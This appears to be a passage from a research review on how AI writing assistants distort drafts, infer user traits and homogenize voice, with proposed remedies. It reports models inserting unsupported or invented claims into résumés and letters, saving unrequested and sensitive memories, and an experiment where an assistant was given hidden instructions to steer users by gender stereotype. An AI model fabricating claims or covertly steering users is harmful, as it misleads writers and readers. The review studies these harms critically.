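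Takano also added to each advertisement a requirement that the applicant didn't meet. In nearly half the cases, the model wrote that the applicant met it. A newer model, Claude Fable 5, did this much less often and invented no names, but 18 of its 20 résumés still contained unsupported claims. This is a small study by one researcher, but it shows that a model can shape a draft to fit what the reader is looking for, which needn't involve any guess about the applicant's group.

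### Whether models notice

On average, the models in MirageBench flagged almost as many of their own claims as the judge did, but some flagged far too few and others far too many. Qwen3-8B flagged 13.0% of its claims, though it had the worst score from the judge. Kimi-K2.5 flagged 58.2% of its claims, though its score from the judge was about average.

Across the 12 models, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.60, so the models with the lowest estimates of their own over-inference tended to produce the most. Sun and colleagues make this a headline finding, though they call it exploratory. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, and much of the effect comes from two small models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Without them, the correlation is −0.33, which could easily be chance with ten models. The safer conclusion is that a model's own estimate doesn't reliably indicate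 whether it is more faithful than another model.

A model's self-audit is more useful for comparing the model's answers with each other. When the judge rated one answer worse than the model's median and another better, the self-audit put the two in the right order 83% of the time for Qwen3.6-plus and 58% for Qwen3-8B. Guessing would give 50%.

Models also do much better when inference is the whole task. When they were asked to list everything they could reasonably infer from the three facts, the judge marked only 0.7% to 4.6% of their inferences as incorrect. Sun and colleagues call the contrast with the drafts "behavioral dishonesty", which seems too strong, because someone who asks for a convincing letter is asking for a different kind of text. Still, the contrast suggests that models often have the information they would need to leave a claim out.

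### Guesses that stay in memory

An unsupported claim in a draft affects one text. If an assistant saves the claim to memory, it can affect every later one.

In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had each model keep notes on two fictional users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's notes grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth. GLM-5.1 reached 121.5, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed at about 15 because it kept replacing old entries. The five models whose notes grew fastest removed at most 5% of entries per round.

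Two users are too few to estimate how fast such notes grow. The models were also instructed to keep earlier entries unless the user contradicted them, so some growth was inevitable. Stronger evidence of a problem is that the researchers never saw a model withdraw an inference because of something the user said later, though the prompt allowed it. GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in round two and kept it after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

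Memories saved about real users appear much better supported. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about users who donated their data. GPT-4o classified 77% of the memories as stating or paraphrasing what the user had said, 14% as following logically from it, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some memories in the last two groups may still have been accurate, because GPT-4o didn't have access to files that users had uploaded.

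Genre probably explains part of the difference from MirageBench. A letter of recommendation is expected to describe achievements even when the model has no information about any, whereas an assistant can skip saving when there is nothing to save.

Still, 9% of these memories comes to about three doubtful entries for each user who had any. Dash and colleagues found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of the memories, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports nearly the same share among 7,051 memory updates. Earlier memories may also influence later ones. New memories shared more wording with a user's history when the researchers included older memories in it, although a longer text will always contain more matching words.

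One user asked ChatGPT for "bands like Nirvana", and it saved the memory "User likes Nirvana." The guess is sensible, but the user might have been making a playlist for a friend. Unless the system records where each memory came from, the model will treat the guess as something the user said when it writes the next draft. A judge who saw only the saved memories would label the line "I'm a big Nirvana fan" in that draft as grounded.

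## What writers accept and what readers conclude

A letter with an invented achievement, or a bio that calls someone a big Nirvana fan, is used only if the person who asked for it accepts it. The largest test of how well people check such drafts is in a paper by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), which has appeared under two titles, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* and *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*. It reports five studies, three of which included a total of 2,939 writers.

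In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinions on three political proposals, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For every proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then received the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph, and wrote its own version. The writers edited the model's draft until they felt it reflected their opinion, then chose between it and their own paragraph.

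Writers edited only 23% of the AI's drafts, mostly by changing a few words. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's draft outright, even though they had already written their own paragraph and saved no work by choosing the draft. About half of those who preferred the draft said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

People would probably edit a cover letter more carefully, because more depends on it. The instructions also asked writers to check the opinion, whereas other experiments ask them to restore their own style.

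### How the drafts changed the readers' impressions

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs on 29 questions about the text and its writer, without knowing that AI had produced some of them. The researchers then compared each writer's own paragraph with the AI's version, including any edits. They left out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, since the AI's version would probably never be sent.

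Readers' impressions shifted on all 29 questions. The table shows some of the changes, with the points rounded.

| Impression of the text or writer | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23 points out of 100 |
| Optimistic | +10 points |
| Clear | +9 points |
| Confident | +7 points |
| Politically extreme | +4 points |
| Angry | −3 points |
| More educated | odds multiplied by 5.3 |
| Higher income | odds multiplied by 4.4 |
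| Native English speaker | odds multiplied by 4.1 |
| White | odds multiplied by 1.1 |

Odds ratios can make effects look larger than they are. If half of readers would take a writer for a native speaker from the writer's own paragraph, multiplying the odds by 4.1 raises that share to 80%. If 90% already would, the share rises to 97%. The ratio for "White" would raise a share of 80% to just over 81%.

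Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' descriptions of themselves. The impressions were less accurate when readers saw the AI's versions than when they saw the writers' own prose, so the AI's versions didn't simply reveal qualities that the writers' prose had hidden.

The writers also came across as more alike. Ratings varied significantly less for the AI's versions on 22 of the 29 questions. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5. The three models distorted impressions by nearly the same amount, but the distortion depended on what the writer gave the model. Averaged over the 20 questions with a 0–100 scale, impressions shifted by 10.2 points when the model received only the agreement rating and by 9.8 when it received bullet points. When the model received the whole paragraph, they shifted by 5.9 points if it was asked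 to "improve" the paragraph and by 4.5 if it was asked to "rewrite" it.

### Warnings, a prompt and a choice of drafts

Writers welcomed some of these changes but not others. On a scale where 50 means ambivalent, they rated the idea of AI making their writing clearer at 81 and the idea of it making their political views seem more extreme at 35, yet they approved drafts that did both.

To find out whether writers were unaware of the problem, Röttger and colleagues showed some of 669 new writers a pop-up with warnings such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the drafts or preferred them. The researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation, but the result doesn't fully support this. The pop-up described a general tendency, so a writer could believe it and still think that the draft on the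 screen was fine. Showing writers how readers had rated that particular draft would be a stronger test.

The next study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, tested whether the drafts themselves could be fixed. The models worked from bullet points, which had produced a larger shift in perceived extremity than the main study's average. The shift was 7.4 points without any intervention and 6.2 points when the prompt included 113 extra words explaining the problem and telling the model to preserve the writer's stance. That difference could be chance (p = 0.08), though the added text may have helped a little.

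Reranking worked better. The model wrote ten candidate paragraphs, and two further models, trained on the ratings from the main study, made predictions about them. One predicted how readers would rate the stance in each candidate, f(y). The other used the bullet points to predict how readers would have rated the stance in the writer's own paragraph, g(b). On this scale 50 is neutral, so the extra extremity of a candidate is

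δ = |f(y) − 50| − |g(b) − 50|

The software multiplied the size of δ by 0.688 if the candidate was too extreme and by 0.448 if it was too moderate, then picked the candidate with the lowest result. The two weights are the shares of writers who objected to each kind of error. Suppose the writer's own paragraph would score 70 and three candidates would score 82, 74 and 66. Their values of δ are 12, 4 and −4, which become 8.3, 2.8 and 1.8 after weighting, so the writer gets the slightly too moderate one. (The formula only looks at the distance from 50. A paragraph at 30, arguing the opposite side, would get a perfect score, although a model working from the writer's reasons is unlikely to produce one.)

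Reranking cut the shift in perceived extremity by 54.6%, to 3.4 points, but the share of drafts that writers preferred to their own paragraph fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The selected drafts also did less to make writers seem confident, clear and knowledgeable, which writers had said they liked. Readers tend to see extreme writers as confident and clear, so it is hard to make writers seem less extreme without also making them seem less confident and clear. A developer who wants people to use its assistant therefore has little reason to adopt reranking.

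### Trust and persuasion

The last two studies measured what readers did with their impressions. In the first, 802 readers received 20p per paragraph and decided how much to pass on to the author. They were told that the author would get three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers passed on 1.56p more when AI had written the paragraph. In the second, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI's paragraphs moved their ratings 1.41 points further than the writers' own did.

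The effects on trust and persuasion both depended on how much the AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer. The advantage was 2.49p in trust and 2.87 points in persuasion where it had changed them most. The advantage in trust fell to 0.58p where it had changed them least, and there was no detectable difference in persuasion.

Röttger and colleagues suggest that the gains come specifically from distortion, but their design can't show this because they didn't assign distortion at random. They picked the pairs of paragraphs whose ratings differed most and least, and the AI's version probably differs most where the writer's own paragraph was weakest. The biggest average change was in how informative the text seemed, so readers may simply have trusted and followed better arguments.

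### One voice for everybody

A stereotype of each writer's group would push different writers in different directions. Suppose readers of the writers' own paragraphs rate graduates at 70 for apparent education and everyone else at 50. A default voice might bring both groups to 80, which raises the average and closes the gap. A stereotype might make graduates sound more like the typical graduate and the others less educated than they are, with scores of 80 and 40. The average of the two scores would stay at 60, but the gap would double from 20 points to 40.

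The results from Röttger and colleagues look like the effect of a default voice. On average, the models' drafts pushed writers toward one privileged profile, and the ratings moved closer together. The models also had little basis for a stereotype, since they received opinions and reasons but no demographic details.

This isn't conclusive, because the main results pool all the writers. If a model used a different style for each group, the writing within each group would become more alike, and total variation could fall even while the differences between groups grew. A paragraph about vaccination also gives a model less opportunity to stereotype than a description of someone's home does.

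Models also pull work emails toward one style. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), people played a human resources officer and wrote emails such as one refusing a new engineer's request for a private office. Gemini 3 Flash rated more than 600 emails for formality and empathy. The players' emails varied widely, while the models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic. When models rewrote the players' emails, they moved them toward that style, and the emails furthest from it changed most.

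The models also had trouble writing any other way. When told to aim for the lowest score on both scales, Qwen3 30B produced casual, unsympathetic emails only after seeing examples by people. Writers still have a practical reason to accept the default. GPT-4o, which judged whether each email had achieved its goal, passed 23.5% of the players' emails and about half of those by the two best models. A model's rewrite usually improved a player's chances of passing. Human recipients may judge the emails differently.

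*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compares people's editing with models' editing more closely. The researchers used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT, along with an expert's feedback on each essay and the student's own revision. They gave the same first drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then compared the texts' meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with more similar meanings.

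The students' revisions were small and went in different directions. All three models moved the essays further and in a common direction, to a region that contained none of the students' essays. They also cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, replacing personal experience with impersonal argument. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, the models could change the meaning. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars don't outweigh the cons, so America may not be ready. Claude Haiku kept the conclusion but wrote that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, which supports the opposite conclusion.

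The same paper includes a trial in which 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o mini. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without AI rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied with the result. Their essays were 68.9% more likely to take a neutral position. The researchers randomized access but not how much people used the assistant, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

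The finding that essays were more neutral seems to contradict Röttger and colleagues' finding that writers came across as more extreme. The results possibly differ because Röttger and colleagues' models were given the writer's position and argued for it more crisply than the writer had, whereas a question about money and happiness lets a model answer that it depends. A single default voice could produce both results, though neither study tested this.

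### Indian writers and American suggestions

A model's default voice can hide a trait that the writer's own text would have shown. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write about a favorite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

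With AI suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical. Most of this increase came from Indian participants writing more like Americans. A classifier correctly identified the writer's country for 90.6% of texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 60%. That is barely better than always answering "India", which would have been right for 55% of the people who had suggestions.

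GPT-4o always suggested Christmas as the first festival and pizza or sushi as the first food, but it switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context. Even those suggestions weren't always faithful to Indian culture. Without AI, one participant described making biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and eating it with lemon pickle and date chutney. With suggestions, another participant praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices" and aromatic rice. Agarwal and colleagues see this as an outsider's view of Indian food. It could equally be how GPT-4o praises any dish, and they didn't compare it with suggestions about pizza.

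Models also appear to default to a privileged applicant when they write college admission essays. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025), researchers trained classifiers on real applicants' essays and ran them on essays written by several models. Depending on the model, the classifiers attributed 74% to 90% of the generated essays to applicants with college-educated parents, and 60% to 95% to private school students, although 85% of the real applicants had gone to public schools. But most of the models wrote more like applicants with below-median grades, so the default isn't privileged in every respect. The classifiers were trained on human writing, so their predictions about generated text may be less reliable.

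### How to separate the two accounts

The deciding experiment would keep the facts the same and change only the cue. Writers from two groups would each supply notes and a text of their own. From each set of notes, a model would write one draft without any cue, one with a cue for group A and one with a cue for group B, such as a first name or a saved memory. Readers who didn't know where the texts came from would then rate them on the questions that Röttger and colleagues used. Two differences matter:

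default shift = rating of the draft without a cue − rating of the writer's own text

stereotype shift = rating of the draft with cue A − rating of the draft with cue B

If a default voice fully explains the results, the stereotype shift should be about zero. If stereotypes matter, changing the cue should change the ratings, even when the cue is wrong about the writer. The experiment would need several drafts per cue and some open-ended requests, such as bios.

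Readers might also rate a stereotyped draft as typical of a group whose members would find it false. Adding texts by outsiders who imitate the group, as Wang and colleagues did, would show whether the drafts are more like those imitations than like the members' own writing.

### A bias that researchers planted

Whether writers would catch a stereotype matters even if current assistants mostly use a default voice. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, June 2026) tested this by deliberately giving an assistant a gender bias.

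In a supervised lab, 123 students each wrote a career plan for a fictional recent graduate. The graduate's biography was one of four, each with a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some used Llama 3.3 70B instructed to consider only the graduate's experience and skills, and some used the same model with hidden instructions to steer men and women toward stereotypical jobs. Students with an assistant had to send it at least three messages, but they wrote the final text themselves.

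A classifier then labeled every sentence as agentic (about goals, independence or achievement) or communal (about warmth and cooperation). An essay's agency score is its share of agentic sentences. The table shows the average scores, the gap between them, and Cohen's d, which is the gap divided by the typical spread of scores. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The last column shows how often the recommended job matched the stereotype for the graduate's gender.

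| Assistant | Essays about men | Essays about women | Gap | Cohen's d | Stereotypical job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 0.66 | 45% |
| Neutral | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 39% |
| Biased | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 1.51 | 71% |

The bias appeared in the students' essays, almost entirely in those about women. With the biased assistant, students gave a job that mostly women do to 70% of the women in their essays, compared with 15% with the neutral one. None of the 42 students who used the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual, and they rated its influence slightly lower than the other students rated the neutral assistant's.

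The evidence that the biased assistant widened the gap is stronger when it is compared with the neutral assistant than with writing alone. Hossain and colleagues write that both differences were significant, but going by the spreads they report, the difference between the biased assistant (0.242) and writing alone (0.117) is only about 1.7 standard errors, which falls short of the usual threshold. The overall conclusion probably holds, because women's scores alone were significantly lower with the biased assistant than in either of the other conditions.

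They also suggest that a neutral assistant may reduce the stereotypes people bring to the task. The gap shrank mainly because the men's scores fell, from 0.750 to 0.676, while the women's hardly rose. A default voice that makes everyone sound alike would have this effect without correcting anyone's beliefs. The neutral assistant's users also recommended male-dominated jobs to 60% of the women and 62% of the men.

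The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary assistants pass on a gender bias, because its assistant was instructed to be biased. When the neutral version wrote career plans by itself, the gender gap in them was close to zero. The students were also writing about a stranger, whereas someone reading a plan for her own career knows more about what is missing from it. However, the political writers knew their own opinions and still changed little.

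### Misattributed views

Researchers have measured this harm directly. In the main political study, readers judged the writers to be more extreme than the writers' own paragraphs suggested, and the writers objected to that kind of change. The possible effects outside an experiment, such as a quarrel with a relative or more hostility between parties, have so far been argued for but not measured.

The writer's own opinion may change too. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) notes that experiments have found changes both in the views people express with AI and in the opinions they hold afterward. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, with 2,582 participants in all, in which the researchers again introduced the bias themselves, this time through autocomplete suggestions that favored one side of an issue. Participants'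 attitudes in a later survey moved toward that side.

### Lost opportunities

Some people lose opportunities because they submit AI drafts, but the measured losses come from the text sounding like AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analyzed 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. The program banned generative AI, yet 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that a detector classified as mainly AI-written.

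The essays improved after ChatGPT appeared, especially in grammar, style and clarity. But in the 2023 and 2024 admissions cycles, each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by about 1.5 percentage points compared with similar applicants. The average applicant who used AI submitted 2.3 such essays, which lowered their chance by about 3.5 points in total. Isley and colleagues controlled for about 400 details from the applications, but applicants who use AI could still differ in ways these details don't capture.

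The program didn't screen essays for AI, so any penalty probably came from readers' suspicions. In an experiment, admissions staff could tell AI-written essays from human ones better than chance but made many mistakes. They gave lower scores to essays they suspected. International applicants used AI far more than domestic ones (69% compared with 39% in 2025), so more of them risk this penalty.

*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) reports similar effects of suspicion in three online experiments. Participants gave lower writing ratings to fictional freelance writers they suspected of using AI, and these writers also did worse in hiring decisions. There was some evidence that the harm falls more heavily on certain demographic groups.

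Readers can also lose a good first impression of a writer when they learn that AI was involved. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 people in Japan rate the writers of various texts, then told them that AI had written or edited a certain percentage of each text. Ratings of the writers' trustworthiness, competence, caring and likability generally fell, most of all for personal writing. In six studies with nearly 4,000 people, described in the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, participants judged people especially harshly for using AI to write love letters, apologies and wedding vows. The extra trust that Röttger and colleagues measured may therefore depend on readers not suspecting that AI was involved.

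None of these studies measured whether a stereotyped draft has kept anyone from getting a job or a university place. A woman whose application undersells her ambition could plausibly be rejected because of it, and the planted bias shows how a writer might not notice the problem in such a draft.

### Exposure of an undisclosed trait

So far, this harm is also supported only by argument. An assistant that remembers a user's questions about visas and daycare could write them a team-page bio that mentions balancing work with a young family or settling into a new country. Colleagues would then learn something the user hadn't chosen to tell them, or believe a wrong guess.

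The closest measurement is the test on German résumés, in which a classifier could often identify the gender of a deleted name from the remaining words. A draft can therefore carry traces of a trait, but the test doesn't show whether an employer would notice them, and most résumés have a name at the top anyway.

On average, the measured effects are the opposite. Drafts made British writers more likely to pass as native English speakers, and suggestions made Indian writers harder to identify. This may protect writers who fear discrimination, but as Röttger and colleagues point out, it can also be a loss for those who want readers to know who they are. Someone who would have written about worshipping Lakshmi and lighting earthen lamps at Diwali may instead send a paragraph about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

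## Ways to keep stereotypes out of a draft

The warnings and reranking that Röttger and colleagues tested apply only after a model has written something. Other remedies act earlier, and the earliest shows users what the model has guessed about them.

### Showing the guess on a dashboard

Chen and colleagues built such a display in 2024 from their probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B. Their prototype, TalkTuner, shows the current readings for the user's age, gender, education and class in a panel beside the chat, each with a confidence from 0 to 100%. Every reading starts as "unknown" and changes during the conversation. A user who disagrees can pin a reading, for example by setting "male" to 100% or 0%. The software then steers the model to match that setting while it writes a new answer.

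Nineteen people asked TalkTuner for an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task with an ordinary chat window, one with the readings, and one with both the readings and the controls. After six rounds of conversation, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all rounds, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

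Ten participants said their trust in the chatbot depended on whether its readings of them were correct. But the controls also exposed stereotypes, which reduced trust. When one man set his class to "low", the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. A woman who also got better answers that way said it made her sad that the settings "didn't actually match my profile".

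Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the readings. Even so, the group rated its wish to see them at 6.1 out of 7 and its wish to use the controls at 6.0. Most participants were students or researchers, so other people may react differently.

For drafts, the main weakness of pinning is that the model still stereotypes the user after the group is corrected. The chatbot suggested dresses to one man because it took him for a woman. If it made the same mistake in his bio, pinning "male" might replace a typical woman's hobbies with a typical man's, and he may have neither. Setting every group to 0% might avoid this, but Neplenbroek and colleagues mostly failed when they steered models toward "no information".

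A dashboard also depends on the accuracy of its probes. If it used Gemma's age probe, which classed every user as a child, users would be correcting a guess that the model may not have made. However, Chen and colleagues noticed several cases where a reading was wrong about the user but matched the chatbot's answers, as with the dresses.

### Correcting profiles and memories

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reflective Layer, a later tool that doesn't need access to activations. It extracts facts from a user's exported ChatGPT history and has a model draw inferences from them. Each inference comes with a confidence score and links to the messages behind it.

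Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 of these inferences and judged 77% of them accurate. Participants picked about half of the inferences because they stood out, and the software picked the rest because it scored them as the most sensitive, so the 77% figure doesn't measure the accuracy of a typical inference.

The links are most useful when an inference is wrong. One participant pasted in a job description while applying for the job, and the tool mistook a detail in it for a fact about the participant. A cover letter based on that would credit the applicant with what the employer had asked for. The tool also inferred a habit from another participant's single request, and she wanted to be able to tell it that it was wrong.

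The tool shows what a model could infer from someone's history, which may not be what ChatGPT inferred when it answered. Commercial assistants offer a simpler control by letting users manage the notes saved about them. ChatGPT's users can review, update and delete their memories. According to the American nonprofit Common Sense Media (2026), Claude keeps a background profile of each user that shapes its responses, and users can edit it.

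These controls don't affect new guesses that the model makes from the wording of a request. Users also have to know the controls exist. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), one interviewee complained that people "can't choose to improve or modify memories". Another wanted the assistant to explain why it had used a particular memory.

Developers can also restrict what an assistant saves. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive information, such as a user's race, religion or health, unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o check real ChatGPT memories against the European Union's legal definition of sensitive data, and it flagged 7% of them, most often for health. Users had rarely asked ChatGPT to save anything, so the policy seems to have failed in some cases. The 7% is uncertain, though, because GPT-4o's labels matched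 the researchers' own only 74% of the time.

The same researchers tried removing the cue before the message reached the assistant. Their software rewrites "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" as "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94% of the rewritten questions no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. This suits requests for advice, but someone who wants a personal letter has to supply personal facts.

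### Recording where a fact came from

The memory "User likes Nirvana" doesn't show that it began as a guess. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what AI agents do, recommends storing each memory with its source, supporting evidence, confidence and history of changes. It also recommends keeping observations, extracted facts, inferences and revised memories separate.

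Ghostwriting needs one more label, for details that the model made up. In one of Dash and colleagues' examples, a user asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to "something more interesting", and ChatGPT saved a memory that the person was now creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The person may well have been fictional, but without a label, a later draft could present the job as real.

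With such labels, an assistant could use what the user stated, ask the user to confirm what it inferred, and leave out what it generated. The labels would need to link to the user's messages, because models are unreliable when they check their own claims.

Every later step also has to follow the labels. *StepWrite* (2025) describes a tool for writing by voice that asks the user questions and then checks the draft against the answers. For this check, the model is instructed to treat names, locations and other details from memory as "verified facts", unless they conflict with the user's current words. But a stored guess that the user is a Nirvana fan could still appear in the draft and pass the check if the user doesn't mention music.

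### Asking, or leaving a blank

The assistant can ask the user for missing facts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. Under the version quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. One of its examples of a harmful mistake is sending an ex a text meant for the user's spouse. In most cases, however, the assistant should attempt the task first and then tell the user what information would improve the result.

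This amounts to asking when

p(wrong) × cost of being wrong > cost of asking

If a question takes the user 30 seconds to answer and a wrong line in a letter takes ten minutes to fix, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. The line "I love camping" from the earlier example is wrong 52% of the time, so the assistant should ask before writing it. But the model has to estimate that chance itself, and a strong stereotype makes it too confident, so it would skip the question when the user most needed it.

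Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies less on rules and mostly describes factors and priorities for Claude to weigh. Anthropic hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out suitable rules itself. This approach also depends on the model noticing that it is guessing about the user.

Asking the user about every missing detail would be tiresome, so it is often better for the model to leave a placeholder, such as "[an achievement you're proud of]". The user gets the draft without having to answer questions first, and nobody will mistake the placeholder for a fact. But the draft looks unfinished, which users and the people who rate a model's answers may dislike.

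Researchers have started to build and test systems that ask the user for missing information. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), a model reads a draft of a clinical note and asks the provider the one question that would most improve it. The model is not allowed to introduce a drug, test or value that isn't in the transcript or the draft, and it can decline to ask if the note is already adequate.

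*In With the Old* (2026) tests whether a model's questions identify the information missing from a document, and then whether the corrected document contains anything invented. The researchers define invention narrowly. For example, they allow a claim that losing a laptop caused financial damage, because they consider such arguments useful in drafting. The same rule would probably allow "passion for adventure" in a dating profile. Both projects deal with missing facts about a case, but a stereotype about the writer is harder to spot because it doesn't leave an obvious gap.

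Collecting facts first may not be enough either. For *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, 81 people listed details for personal texts such as wedding vows and apology letters, and o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote drafts from their lists. The participants still reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts. The lists could be as short as 30 characters, but the prompt for the vows asked for about 150 words and prohibited placeholders, which almost forces a model to invent something.

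### Giving the model the writer's own text

A model might pick up a writer's voice from samples of their writing, but not from facts about them. *GhostWriter* (Yeh, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) describes an editor that analyzes the user's style again after every 100 new characters. It shows the user a description of their tone, word choice and sentence structure, which they can edit or lock. A separate page holds background information about the document. Because the style comes from the user's own writing, the model doesn't need to guess their age or gender.

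In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested a similar idea with 176 people. Everyone wrote an email without AI, a project proposal with plain suggestions from GPT-4o, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", the same model presented as a writing coach. The suggestions were at most one sentence long and appeared only on request. Half of the participants also supplied a writing sample, which GPT-4o summarized as five style features and used in its suggestions.

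| Measure | Proposal, compared with email | Cover letter, compared with email | Effect of the writing sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the text is one's own (1–7) | −1.03 | −0.85 | +0.43 |
| Workload (1–7) | −0.88 | −0.91 | +0.05 |
| Quality (1–7) | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Share of the text from AI | +31 points | +28 points | +5 points |

The first two columns are hard to interpret because each kind of help came with a different kind of document. People might feel less attached to a proposal than to an email even without AI. The effect of the sample is better evidence, because the researchers assigned it at random. The sample recovered a little under half of the lost sense of ownership. Part of that gain could come from the act of supplying a sample, since people tend to feel more ownership of a text when they have put more into it.

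Feeling ownership of a text also doesn't prove that it kept the writer's style. Without a sample, the suggestions for cover letters often included stock phrases such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset". Zhang and colleagues give "I thrive in dynamic environments where innovation meets impact" as an example of a better match. The model wrote it for someone whose sample was a graduate-school personal statement. To an outsider, the second phrase sounds about as generic as the first. The people who supplied samples accepted more of the AI's text and felt that more of it was theirs, so a sample could make it harder for writers to notice a sentence that doesn't match their style.

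Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied both writers and readers in *It was 80% me, 20% AI*. Nineteen professional writers each wrote two short passages with GPT-4, one with a version given a sample of their work and one with an ordinary version. Most preferred the personalized version and felt it helped preserve their voice. Some worried that they would accept too many of its suggestions, but the writers accepted suggestions from both versions at about the same rate.

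Thirty keen readers then compared passages by six of these writers. On a scale where 5 means that a human probably wrote the passage alone, they gave the writers' solo work 3.73, the passages written with personalized AI 3.00 and those written with ordinary AI 3.09. These ratings show that readers could distinguish AI-assisted work from solo work to some extent, although the abstract says they couldn't. Their ratings of how well the two AI versions preserved the writer's voice didn't differ significantly. With so few readers, the study could have missed a small benefit from personalization, but the writers' preference for it isn't evidence that it worked.

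### Writing for the reader of the document

A model can't tell from a sample of someone's writing who will read the new text. Van Koevering and Field suggested training models to match formality to the type of document, so that a chatty request wouldn't lead to a less formal email.

They didn't test this, but the training could work as follows. Developers would write each request in several tones, with the same facts and the same recipient, and score the resulting drafts with

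score = quality − λ × difference in formality between the drafts

where λ sets how much the difference counts. A model that wrote a stiffer email for "I need to email my professor" than for "Could you perhaps guide me" would lose points.

Emma is the closest thing to a test of writing for an audience, although Zhang and colleagues used a prompt, not training, to make the model improve the letter's tone and its fit with the reader. The suggestions were consistently polished and encouraging, but when writers hadn't supplied a sample, Emma's style sometimes overrode theirs. Some suggestions also sounded more confident than the rest of the letter justified.

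Training of this kind could likewise replace a guess about the user with a default voice. Someone who jokes with their boss would get the same email as someone who has never met theirs, unless the model knew about the relationship. The training could also bring in stereotypes about the reader, since models already use more emotional language in persuasive messages to women. A draft with the right formality can also still include invented details, such as a hobby.

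### Editing the draft by hand

Writers have a last chance to fix a draft when they edit it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, participants edited some AI-generated drafts until the drafts sounded right and wrote other texts without AI. The researchers compared the texts using a model trained to recognize authors by their style.

Editing moved the drafts 0.55 standard deviations closer to the participants' own writing and 0.41 further from the AI's. Each person's edits also moved the draft closer to their own style than to other people's. But the edited drafts were still 1.43 standard deviations closer to the AI's writing than to the participants' own. They were also more like other people's edited drafts than like their own editor's unassisted writing.

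The participants didn't seem to notice. They rated their edited drafts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone, and their ratings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the measured similarity. The software may measure habits that writers don't care about. It also compared texts of different kinds, such as an apology with a eulogy, which may have made the edited drafts look less like the participants' own writing than they were.

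Even so, 58 of the 81 participants said they would prefer to edit an AI draft the next time they had to write something personal. Twenty would rather write alone, and three would use the draft unedited.

### When users want their identity to show

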